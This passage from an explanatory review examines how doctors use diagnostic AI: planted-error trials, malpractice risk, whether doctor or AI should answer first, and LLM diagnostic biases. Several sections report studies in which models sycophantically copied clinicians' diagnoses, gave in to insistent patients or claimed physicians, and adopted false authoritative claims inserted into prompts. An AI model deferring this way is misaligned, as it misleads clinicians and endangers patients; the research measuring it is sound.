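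The task was also very artificial. The physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label, and they weren't told whether the AI had been validated. A real doctor would have a history, an examination and test results to check the AI against. But real feedback is usually much worse than in the experiment, and a doctor who can't learn from 60 clear, immediate results is unlikely to learn much from a few late, ambiguous ones.

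### Do planted errors overstate everyday harm?

Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice almost certainly overstate the total harm from a good AI, because the errors are so frequent. In Lahore, the doctors given flawed advice received it in half of their cases, and in the mammogram experiment the advice was wrong in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. In the lung trial, the AI was wrong in only 2.3% of readings. If the AI in Lahore had been wrong in 5% of cases, and doctors had still lost 29 to 37 points of accuracy on those cases, their average accuracy would have fallen by less than two points instead of 14 to 18. Doctors could easily gain more than that from correct advice on the other 95%.

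Experiments may also overstate the damage done by each error, but this is less clear. Volunteers know that a wrong answer hurts nobody, so they may check less carefully than they would at work. Researchers also choose which cases get wrong AI advice, and they have an obvious reason to pick ones that doctors could otherwise get right. Errors that an AI makes on its own tend to fall on hard cases. In the lung trial, most of them were on cases where the doctor didn't have the right answer to begin with.

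But frequent errors may also make participants more cautious. A doctor who catches an AI inventing an electromyogram in the second case will probably read the third recommendation more carefully. If the AI has instead been right about the last 50 patients, the doctor has little reason to check its next recommendation, so a rare error could do more harm than one planted in an experiment. None of these experiments tested this by varying the error rate.

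There is little evidence from ordinary care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers compared doctors' notes on patients who had used a chatbot called PreA with notes on patients who hadn't. If doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, the notes should have differed. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

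They take this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. It does suggest that the doctors weren't copying wholesale, but we would expect the same result if they mostly ignored the chatbot. The comparison also pools all patients, so it could easily miss a few cases in which a wrong suggestion changed a doctor's mind.

The study in Nigeria by Abaluck and colleagues is less reassuring, because the LLM often gave bad suggestions even though nobody had planted errors. The health workers followed these almost as readily as the good ones. Wrong advice is rare only when the AI is good at the task, so for other tasks the experiments with planted errors are a better guide to what doctors will do.

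### The legal risk of overruling an AI

Doctors also have a legal reason to follow AI advice, whether or not they believe it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a study in *NEJM AI* in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented two invented malpractice cases to mock juries. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer, and the patient died.

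Jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist disagreed than when the AI had also found nothing. After such a disagreement, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the lung case. Fewer did when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

In both cases the AI was right, and the jurors knew how badly things had turned out. In the clinic, the radiologist has to decide without knowing whether the flag is a false alarm. A radiologist who worries about a lawsuit can easily avoid blame by ordering another scan whenever the AI flags something. Bernstein warns that such defensive medicine would increase costs and make patients anxious.

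Deferring to the AI isn't legally safe either. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which the use of AI may have played a part. But a doctor who overrules an AI leaves a record of having rejected its warning, which a patient's lawyer can easily explain to a jury. This could push doctors towards accepting more warnings, including wrong ones. So far that prediction is based on mock juries, and the review classes a link between AI and more defensive testing as an untested hypothesis.

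## Should the doctor or the AI give the first opinion?

If doctors accept wrong advice partly because they see it before forming their own view, one precaution is to make them answer first. The doctor treating the woman with the clot would write down "pneumonia" and only then consult the AI. But a doctor who has committed to pneumonia may cling to it when the AI suggests a clot. And if the AI can read what the doctor wrote, it may anchor on that diagnosis, as the doctor anchored on the nurse's, and never suggest a clot.

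If the AI goes first, neither problem arises, but the doctor may anchor on the AI's opinion, as the pathologists did when they estimated tumour cells.

### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They recruited 70 American doctors (39 residents and 31 fully trained), nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases and the 19-point marking scheme were the same as in the first GPT-4 trial. The AI was GPT-4 with detailed instructions to analyse the case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and criticise each proposed diagnosis.

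In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the system and read its five most likely diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary references. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and kept or revised their answers. Graders marked both versions, and the first served as the no-AI baseline.

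| | Average score | Gain over no AI in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% to 90% | |

Everett and colleagues give the AI-alone score as 87% in their results, 90% in their summary and 89.5% in their discussion. They call the last figure a median, so the three may be different averages of the same 30 answers. Whichever figure is right, doctors did not outperform the AI, whether they or the AI gave the first opinion.

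Chance could explain the 3-point difference between the two orders. The confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). These answers matter most to the patient, but they account for only 4 of the 19 marks, so a large lead on them has little effect on the overall score. The result is also less certain than it looks, because it was one of several secondary comparisons and the test treated every case as independent, even though each doctor completed about four. Doctors who do well on one case tend to do well on others, so the interval should probably be wider, and its lower end is already close to zero.

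Doctors in the AI-second group were willing to change their first answers. After they consulted the AI, their scores for diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 of 146 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The improvements also tended to be larger, with 29 of the 52 being at least two marks out of four, while 11 of the 12 declines were of only one mark. No group revised its answers without the AI, so some of these changes may have come from taking a second look at the case.

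Doctors had very low overall scores less often with the AI, whether it gave its opinion first or second. The earlier American trials had not clearly shown this benefit. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gains, because ordinary GPT-4 had barely helped doctors with the same cases in the first trial. That may be right, but the later trial had no group using ordinary GPT-4, and its doctors had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the first trial. The first trial's result was also imprecise enough that the two trials' results may not differ much.

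### How much did the AI copy from the doctors?

The AI was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. But the researcher running the sessions noticed in the transcripts that its analysis often resembled what the doctor had just typed.

To check this, Everett and colleagues took 29 transcripts from each group, all from two of the six cases. For the AI-second transcripts, they counted how many of the doctor's three initial diagnoses also appeared in the AI's list of five. For the AI-first transcripts, they compared the AI's list with the diagnoses that AI-second doctors had given for the same case.

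The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases (14 of 29) when it had seen them, and in 3% (1 of 29) when it hadn't. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

The model and the two cases were the same, so the doctors' answers almost certainly influenced the AI's. A sample of 58 is small, but a gap of 14 to 1 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such comparisons. The bigger weakness is that the two cases may not represent the other four, let alone medicine in general. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the transcripts.

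The finding doesn't show that the AI's advice got worse. The doctors' first answers scored 75% on average, so many of the diagnoses the AI repeated were presumably reasonable. Complete overlap is also a strict measure. If the AI would have listed two of the doctor's diagnoses anyway, adding the third changes little. The AI's next task was to criticise each of the doctor's diagnoses, so it may have listed some only to criticise them. To show harm, the researchers would have to check whether the AI changed its top diagnosis, and whether it picked up the doctors' wrong diagnoses as readily as their right ones.

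Even when it is reasonable for the AI to repeat the doctor's diagnoses, doing so leaves less room for new ones. If the doctor has typed pneumonia, bronchitis and pleurisy (an inflamed lining of the lung), and the AI repeats all three in a list of five, only two places remain for other diagnoses, such as pulmonary embolism.

As the earlier arithmetic showed, the AI's agreement is also less informative when it copies the doctor's answer. In this trial, 97% of AI-second doctors said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. Some of them probably became more confident because the AI had repeated their own answers.

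The copying also makes it hard to interpret the comparison of the two orders. The AI-second group may have scored lower on diagnosis and next steps because the doctors stuck to their first answers, or because the AI gave them less independent advice. Everett and colleagues link the AI's behaviour to sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with its user, but their trial can't separate its effect from the doctors' reluctance to change their answers. Separating the two would require a third group of doctors who answered first but gave the AI only the case.

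### When the AI can't see the doctor's answer

An AI that reads only an image or a sound recording can't copy the doctor's opinion, so studies of such systems isolate the effect of the order on the doctor. Everett and colleagues cite *Who goes first?*, a 2022 radiology study by Fogliato and colleagues, as evidence that radiologists anchor on an AI's findings when they see those findings before making their own assessment. Everett and colleagues suspect the same thing happened to their AI-first group.

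A larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), used photographs of skin conditions. Xu, Hu and colleagues randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians to see the AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Each physician judged 12 images. The two groups' final accuracy differed by 2 percentage points, well within chance, although the interval extends to 9 points in one direction and 5 in the other. In a parallel experiment, 623 members of the public tried to distinguish moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and the difference was half a percentage point.

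Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that the doctor go first, because they found that participants deferred more when the AI went first. They counted as deferential any participant who was wrong on every image that the AI got wrong. Among physicians who saw LLM-written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. But the 153 physicians were spread across eight versions of the experiment, about 19 in each, so this difference amounts to three or four people.

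The measure also doesn't separate deference to the AI from the difficulty of the images. Without the AI, the physicians' first choice was correct for only 11.5% of images, so many of them would have missed the two or three images that the AI got wrong even without seeing its answer. The same problem affects the study's most reassuring finding, which Columbia DBMI describes as physicians holding steady in the face of bad advice, because the physicians had few correct answers for bad advice to change.

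The most discouraging evidence about having the doctor answer first comes from Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. Half saw the AI's answer first. The others listened to the recording and gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change their minds.

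All the participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Answering first made no difference overall.

In the last block, anyone who answered first would have kept every correct answer by ignoring the AI. Yet the group that answered first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI first. The reported spread of scores implies an interval from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it, so answering first may not have reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that it protected anyone.

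The unaided answers of those who went first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the task hadn't become harder, and they must have been giving up correct answers. Their confidence in their unaided answers still fell, and sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

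An AI that is wrong ten times in a row is an extreme test, and a hospital would hopefully notice such a run of errors. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. This should have warned participants that something was wrong, but it may just have confused them.

### Why the better order depends on the AI

In a 2026 review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, W. Michael Brode recommends that doctors form an assessment before consulting an AI. According to Bihorac, Brode also asks developers to design their software to give doctors the chance to do this. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) describes an argument from the same journal that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out.

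A doctor can form an opinion first without showing it to the AI. For example, the doctor can write "pneumonia" in the notes and send the AI only the patient's symptoms, history and test results. If the doctor types the opinion into the chatbot, forming it first won't prevent errors from adding up. In Everett's AI-second group, the doctors answered first and the AI saw their answers.

None of these trials shows that answering first makes doctors more accurate. It might not, because doctors who see the AI's answer first probably accept more of its advice, both good and bad. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example, who is right 70% of the time alone, accepts 60% of the AI's good advice and 30% of its bad advice when the doctor answers first, but 90% and 60% when the AI does.

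| Accuracy of the AI alone | Doctor's final accuracy when answering first | Doctor's final accuracy when seeing the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 82% | 87% |
| 70% | 76% | 76% |
| 60% | 72% | 69% |

With these invented rates, seeing the AI's opinion first is better when the AI is more accurate than the doctor and worse when it is less accurate. The AI in Everett's trial scored well above the unaided doctors, so anchoring on it would usually have helped them. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what would happen with a weak AI, or with a good one on the kind of patient it tends to get wrong.

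Doctors rarely know how accurate an AI is for the patient in front of them, which is a reasonable argument for answering first. In this example, answering first loses 5 points if the AI is good and gains 3 if it is poor. That gain may not be reliable, because participants in the heart-sound study gave up their own correct answers even after answering first. Answering first also records the doctor's unaided judgement, which a hospital could use to work out how often the AI corrects its doctors and how often it misleads them.

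Getting the doctor's opinion first adds a modest amount of time. Everett and colleagues found that cases in the AI-second group took 57 seconds longer on average, or 92 seconds after excluding six doctors who hadn't always followed the instructions.

Patients may also prefer the doctor to give the first opinion. In experiments with written scenarios, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor looked at its output only after making an independent assessment. The order had less effect on whether they would follow the doctor's advice.

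### Judging separately and then comparing

The remaining option is for the doctor and the AI to judge the same case separately and then compare answers. Bihorac suggests that hospitals ask for a demonstration of this before they buy a diagnostic tool. The software could withhold the doctor's answer from the AI until the AI has replied. Everett and colleagues wanted this independence, but they tried to get it by instructing an AI that already had the doctor's answer.

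Someone still has to settle the disagreements, and if the same doctor does it, judging separately first has not yet been shown to help. In the heart-sound experiment and the skin study, the AI never saw the doctors' answers, so the doctors who answered first were already judging separately and then comparing. In both studies, they did no better than the doctors who saw the AI's answer first.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that one person and the AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues tested this by recombining more than 41,000 judgements from ten existing datasets. Four of the datasets were medical and involved skin cancer or colonoscopy. The others covered tasks such as spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders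 would be arrested again.

Across all ten datasets, the tie-break method was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice (interval 3.7 to 5.3). The improvement ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points in individual datasets. The difference came from how each method resolved disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases.

| | First person wrong, AI right (21% of cases) | First person right, AI wrong (13% of cases) |
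|---|---|---|
| Final answer right when the first person sees the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Final answer right when a second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly stuck with their own answer, whether or not it was right. In the tie-break, the second person had no earlier answer to defend and sided with a correct AI twice as often. They also sided with a wrong AI more often, because cases that an AI gets wrong tend to mislead people too. In the formula for second opinions, these rates give a gain over unaided judgement of roughly 4.5 points for advice and 8 for the tie-break. The tie-break gained more because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and with a poor AI it could easily have done worse than advice.

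The comparison is uneven because the tie-break method uses more people. A second person had to step in for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and Berger and colleagues did not add a second person to the advice method. Some of the tie-break method's advantage may therefore come from the second human opinion, which hospitals could get without AI.

The result also depends on who breaks the tie. With a strong performer, accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher than with AI advice, but with a weak one it was 1 to 3 points lower. When the task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people did hardly better than guessing, advice with an explanation sometimes led to higher accuracy than the tie-break. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior doctors for the disputed cases, which would suit a hospital where residents see most patients first.

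Nobody in these datasets worked this way, and only 150 of the 1,229 participants were judging medical images. The second person worked alone and didn't know there was a disagreement. A senior doctor called to a disputed case would know, and might ask what the AI had said, which would reintroduce anchoring.

Every question in the datasets also had only two possible answers, so whenever the first person and the AI disagreed, one of them had to be right. But a breathless patient could have any of a dozen conditions. The resident, the AI and the senior doctor might give three different diagnoses, such as pneumonia, heart failure and asthma, leaving no majority. The disagreement would still be useful if it prompted someone to examine the patient again, but Berger and colleagues' analysis can't show how often that would lead to the right diagnosis.

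Keeping the two opinions apart also doesn't help when the resident's summary leaves out clues. The resident and the AI may then independently make the same wrong diagnosis, and because they agree, the tie-break would never happen.

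## Does the AI have diagnostic biases of its own?

LLMs show diagnostic biases on written tests. One misleading sentence can move an LLM from the right diagnosis to a wrong one, and details that mislead doctors seem to mislead models too. This limits how much an AI second opinion can help, even if the AI never sees the doctor's answer.

### How to test a model for bias

Researchers give the model a case with a known answer, then the same case with a misleading cue added, and measure how far its accuracy falls. Mamede and colleagues made a similar comparison between trap cases and ordinary ones. A doctor who has spent the evening treating pneumonia may already be biased towards that diagnosis, but a model has no recent patients to influence it, so the researchers have to write the cue into the text.

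In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) took 1,273 questions from the American medical licensing exam and added a sentence that pointed to a wrong answer. The sentence said, for example, that a recent patient with similar symptoms had that diagnosis, or that most colleagues favoured it. GPT-4 got 72.7% right without the added sentence. Its score fell by about 5 points on average with one, and by 14 points when the sentence cited colleagues' opinion. The score of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, fell by 20 points on average.

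Some of these cues test gullibility more than bias, since they present a wrong answer as right. In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) had GPT-4 answer as 500 imaginary clinicians and changed only the order or wording of the facts. Petrova (2025) reports the results in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. GPT-4 listed pulmonary embolism every time when a case began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it began with the patient's chronic lung disease.

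GPT-4 also recommended a lung cancer operation in 75% of answers when the text gave the survival rate, but in 12% when it gave the equivalent death rate. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 in earlier studies of doctors. However, the same model simulated all 500 clinicians, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro did not show this effect.

### The same traps for clinicians and models

In a 2026 preprint, *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar gave people and models the same cases, designed to mislead them. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days, and the most probable diagnosis is a common respiratory infection. A second version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago, which brings malaria to mind. Both versions offer the same four answers, including malaria.

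Each of the 47 clinicians, most of them qualified doctors, answered 24 questions drawn from 21 such cases, half with the cue and half without. The 22 models answered the same cases with their reasoning mode switched off, so they could not work through a case at length before choosing.

| | Chose the misleading diagnosis, no cue | Chose it with the cue | Correct, no cue | Correct with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
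| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Three strongest models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

In all 21 cases, the models chose the diagnosis suggested by the misleading cue more often than the clinicians did. Even GPT-5.5, the most resistant model, did so 54% of the time.

The gap between people and models may generally be smaller than it was on these cases. Across all 100 cases that Nadkarni and Omar wrote, the cue made the three strongest models 28 points more likely to choose the misleading diagnosis, compared with 59 points on the 21 cases that clinicians also saw. Those 21 evidently misled models unusually often, and nobody knows how clinicians would have done on the other 79. Switching off reasoning probably also hurt the models' performance, although the clinicians typically spent only about ten seconds on each question.

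The intended answers are also open to dispute. Nadkarni and Omar note that clinicians chose the intended diagnosis 86% of the time without the cue but only 55% of the time with it, and the version with the cue is the one in question. Malaria can kill within days, and many doctors would want to rule it out first in a feverish man just back from Nigeria. In exam questions, a detail like a trip to Nigeria is also usually relevant to the answer, and models have learned from a great many such questions. Choosing malaria was wrong here because the task was to name the most probable diagnosis, but in a clinic the same suggestion might lead to nothing worse than a blood test.

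### Have newer models improved?

Newer models know more medicine, but they don't reliably resist misleading cues. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on questions that Schmidgall and colleagues wrote, and scored each model's resistance to the cues from 0 to 1. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, did best with 0.76. DeepSeek V3, a large model, scored 0.08, well below a tiny Llama model with 0.50. The tiny model may have scored higher partly because it had fewer correct answers that the cues could change.

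*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used more convincing cues, adding one false but plausible medical claim to each question. The average accuracy of 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest without the claim, at 83.5%, but fell to 29.9% with it, even with its reasoning set to high. A few of these errors may have been reasonable, because clinicians who reviewed a sample confirmed that the original answer was still correct in only 84% of cases.

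Misleading cues affect models more when questions include images, according to RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*. Ten models averaged 59.5% on radiology questions with an image, but only 15% to 20% when a misleading cue was added, depending on the type of cue. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, so the cues must have led the models towards wrong answers.

Models also show something like premature closure. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 exam questions. Five leading models still picked a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time instead of declining to answer. These rates overstate the problem because exam questions are written to be answered, but the models also gave inappropriate answers to about 30% of 861 open-ended health questions.

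### Why models agree with their users

Sycophancy probably comes from the way developers train chatbots. After a model has learned from text, people compare its answers and choose the ones they prefer, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like those. If the raters prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement even when the raters are wrong. *Helpful, harmless, honest* describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken to an extreme. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five commercial assistants and concluded that the training was the likely cause.

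In medicine, researchers have mostly studied patients who insist on a wrong diagnosis. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right*, had nine models diagnose 1,391 written cases. Another LLM played the patient, repeating a mistaken belief three times without adding any symptoms. The models ended up ranking the patient's diagnosis first in 23% of conversations. When the belief was a plausible alternative to the right diagnosis, they did so in 32% of conversations on average, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 16% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 11%. When the patient claimed to have a disease that the researchers had made up, Gemma 3 accepted it in half of the conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

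When the patient mildly disagreed without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations. Some of these changes may have corrected a wrong first answer. But when the patient insisted on a plausible alternative, accuracy on the exam cases fell by 11 to 32 points, including about 12 for each of the two commercial models.

A doctor's opinion probably sways a model more than a patient's does. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) challenged five openly available models with false claims about 500 medical questions. After answering correctly, the models gave in to 9.0% of users who claimed to be physicians and 5.1% of those who claimed to be laypeople. After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were 2.6 times as high for users who claimed to be physicians. These rates are much lower than in the study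 by Manoranjan and colleagues, perhaps because each user objected only once and the questions were about medical facts instead of a patient's diagnosis.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a clinician's diagnoses affect an AI's. They used 61 difficult hospital cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models in 21 configurations. Each model listed possible diagnoses from the case alone, then did so again after it was shown a clinician's list and told to do its own analysis.

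When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 points less likely to include it in theirs. GPT-4o was 30 points less likely, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models were 20 points more likely to include it. They could have copied it from the list, so this increase is weak evidence that the clinician's input improved their reasoning.

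Lopez and colleagues also tested whether the models would change their diagnosis when a clinician disagreed. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, but it also switched 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 accepted only about 27% of the arguments for the correct diagnosis and 6% to 7% of those for a wrong one. This resistance makes GPT-5 more useful as a check, because its agreement is stronger evidence that the clinician is right.

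### Anchors in the notes

A doctor who doesn't mention pneumonia to the AI may still pass on the diagnosis, because it is already in the patient's record. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) tests how easily a misleading statement of this kind sways a model.

One study added a sentence to each of 8,627 exam questions. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time when the sentence gave false medical evidence for it, and 49% of the time when the sentence merely asserted that it was the answer. An assertion from an authority raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 for one from the patient. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that false claims did the most damage when they seemed to come from an official source, such as a guideline or a discharge note. Such claims overturned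 69.5% of the models' correct answers.

A referral letter that gives a diagnosis without reasons therefore seems particularly likely to anchor the AI, and the doctor may not be able to tell. In a subset of the questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's visible answers didn't mention the bare assertion, and in 61% of those cases the model had chosen the wrong option that the assertion presented as correct.

Notes can mislead a model even when they contain no opinion. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a patient taking two drugs that prevent infections. The model assumed the patient had HIV and stuck with a diagnosis of Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. Doctors also prescribe those drugs after chemotherapy or a transplant, and the more likely diagnosis was a lymphoma that had come back.

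The order of the facts also matters. In *CLIMB* (2026), GPT-5.6 held simulated consultations with patients who had two equally severe conditions. It found the condition whose symptoms came up first about twice as often as the other, although it had been instructed not to stop at one. If the doctor's summary of the woman with the clot begins with her fever and the shadow on her X-ray, and mentions her knee operation only at the end, that order already favours a diagnosis of pneumonia.

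An AI can also learn bias from skewed patient data. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) describes how training data can include too few patients from some groups, lack information about them or carry wrong labels. Models also learn false claims from text. *Same child, different risk* cites a study in which four commercial LLMs repeated debunked claims about racial differences. Removing a misleading triage note solves the problem for the one patient it affects, but skewed training data can affect every patient in a group, and changing the notes will not correct it.

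### What reduces the effect?

The simplest remedy is to get the AI's list before sharing the doctor's opinion, as Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that readily copy. Their results imply that this would avoid an average loss of 5 points when the doctor is wrong, and 30 points with GPT-4o. It would also give up the 20-point gain when the doctor's list is right, but a doctor who has already written down the correct diagnosis learns little from seeing it copied.

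Doctors who do share their opinion with the AI can say they are unsure of it. On its own, GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs, but this fell to 65.1% after it saw a clinician's list without that diagnosis. Adding a sentence in which the clinician expressed doubt eliminated the drop, and the model still benefited from good lists. But the added sentence did little to return the correct diagnosis to the top of GPT-5's list.

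General warnings work about as poorly on models as they do on people. *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2025) tested the effect of telling GPT to keep cognitive biases in mind. Its answers became 50% longer and discussed bias more than 100 times as often, but the bias fell by only 6.9%. In the radiology study, misleading cues lowered scores on text questions by 4 to 21 points, and an instruction to look for such cues and disregard them recovered 5.6 points.

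More specific instructions can work much better. Nadkarni and Omar told models to give priority to common diseases and not to let details such as travel decide the diagnosis unless they really changed the odds. Across all 100 cases with the cue, the accuracy of the three strongest models rose from 45% to 69%. However, this instruction nearly reveals how the test misleads models, and the cue never pointed to the correct diagnosis. A model that discounts travel would therefore do well on this test but might miss a real case of malaria.

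Evidence for the alternatives also helps. When Zhou and colleagues showed the models a supporting statement for every option, including a true one for the correct answer, accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added claims. But a doctor who has missed the diagnosis can't supply the true statement. It seems sensible for the doctor to ask the model to argue for each alternative, but this experiment didn't test whether the model would produce the right argument by itself.

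Longer reasoning has mixed results. When the model was given a wrong list, it cut GPT-5's loss from 10 points to between 2 and 4, but it did not stop Gemini 3.1 Pro from being misled by the false claims that Zhou and colleagues tested. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models complied with up to 100% of illogical requests about drugs, and that better prompts and extra training made them refuse nearly all of them. Zuo and colleagues (2026) propose using one system to talk to the patient and another to make the diagnosis, and report that this made diagnoses less affected by patients' mistaken beliefs.

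Repeating the question can filter out some errors. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs. The models repeated 32% of the clinician's potentially fatal suggestions at least once, and the filter reduced this to 5%. It kept 73% of the helpful suggestions.

These were repeated answers from one model. A vote among different models should work better if they make different mistakes, but on the 21 cases that clinicians also saw, they mostly made the same ones. When the cue was present, each of the 22 models chose the misleading diagnosis more than half of the time, so a vote would usually have produced that diagnosis too.

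### Does the AI still add information?

A second opinion adds most when the AI's errors are independent of the doctor's, and overlap between their diagnoses does harm when both make the same mistake. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, the models' lists shared at least three diagnoses with the expert clinician's list in 66% of runs before the models saw it, and in 94% afterwards. With material from Everett's trial, the share rose from 8% to 79%, which fits the 48% against 3% that Everett and colleagues had found.

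Nadkarni and Omar's results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose one of their clinicians consults one of the three strongest models and accepts 60% of its good advice and 30% of its bad advice. Suppose also that, within each version of the cases, the clinician's errors are independent of the model's.

| | Cases without the cue | Cases with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone is right | 86% | 55% |
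| AI alone is right | 99% | 39% |
| Clinician with the AI's advice is right | 94% | 55% |
| Chance that the clinician is right when the AI agrees | over 99% | 56% |

The AI's advice raises the clinician's accuracy by 8 points on ordinary cases and by less than one point on the traps. The clinician becomes more accurate overall, but the gap between ordinary cases and traps widens from 32 points to 39. That gap is the measure that suits debiasing, and by that measure the bias has got worse. The AI's agreement is nearly conclusive evidence that the diagnosis is right when the cue is absent but almost no evidence when it is present, and the clinician cannot tell which kind of case they have.

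This is close to a worst case, because the models were not allowed to reason and the cases were especially likely to mislead them. The cue was also in the text, where both the clinician and the AI would read it, but many of the influences on a doctor are not written down. The doctor remembers the four pneumonia patients from earlier in the shift, and the AI has no information about them unless the doctor mentions them. If the AI gets the woman's symptoms, oxygen level, swollen calf and recent operation, it has a good chance of suggesting a clot, but if it gets the triage form, it starts with "chest infection?", as the doctor did.

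## Can the assistance be designed so that doctors catch its errors and keep their skill?

Neither a 20-hour course on AI nor answering before seeing the AI's advice has reliably protected doctors from its mistakes. Designers can instead change the advice by adding a warning, explaining the answer, or replacing the answer with questions. A warning raised doctors' scores in one trial. Explanations seem to help mainly people who know enough to check them, and the best evidence for asking questions comes from studies of students. It is still uncertain whether regular use of AI weakens doctors' own skill.

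### A traffic light on the advice

In June 2026 Qazi and colleagues, whose earlier trial had shown how planted errors mislead trained doctors, reported a test of a warning system. They randomly assigned 72 doctors to diagnose six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations alone or with the recommendations and the warning system. The doctors could consult or ignore each recommendation, and the researchers had again put significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

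Doctors in the warning group saw two cues when they opened a recommendation. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to give them a realistic idea of how far to trust it. The second was a confidence rating for that particular recommendation, averaged from three LLMs of different families and shown as a number and a coloured light. According to the trial's registry entry, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the light is red when the average is below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange when it is at or above that accuracy but below 100%, and green at 100%.

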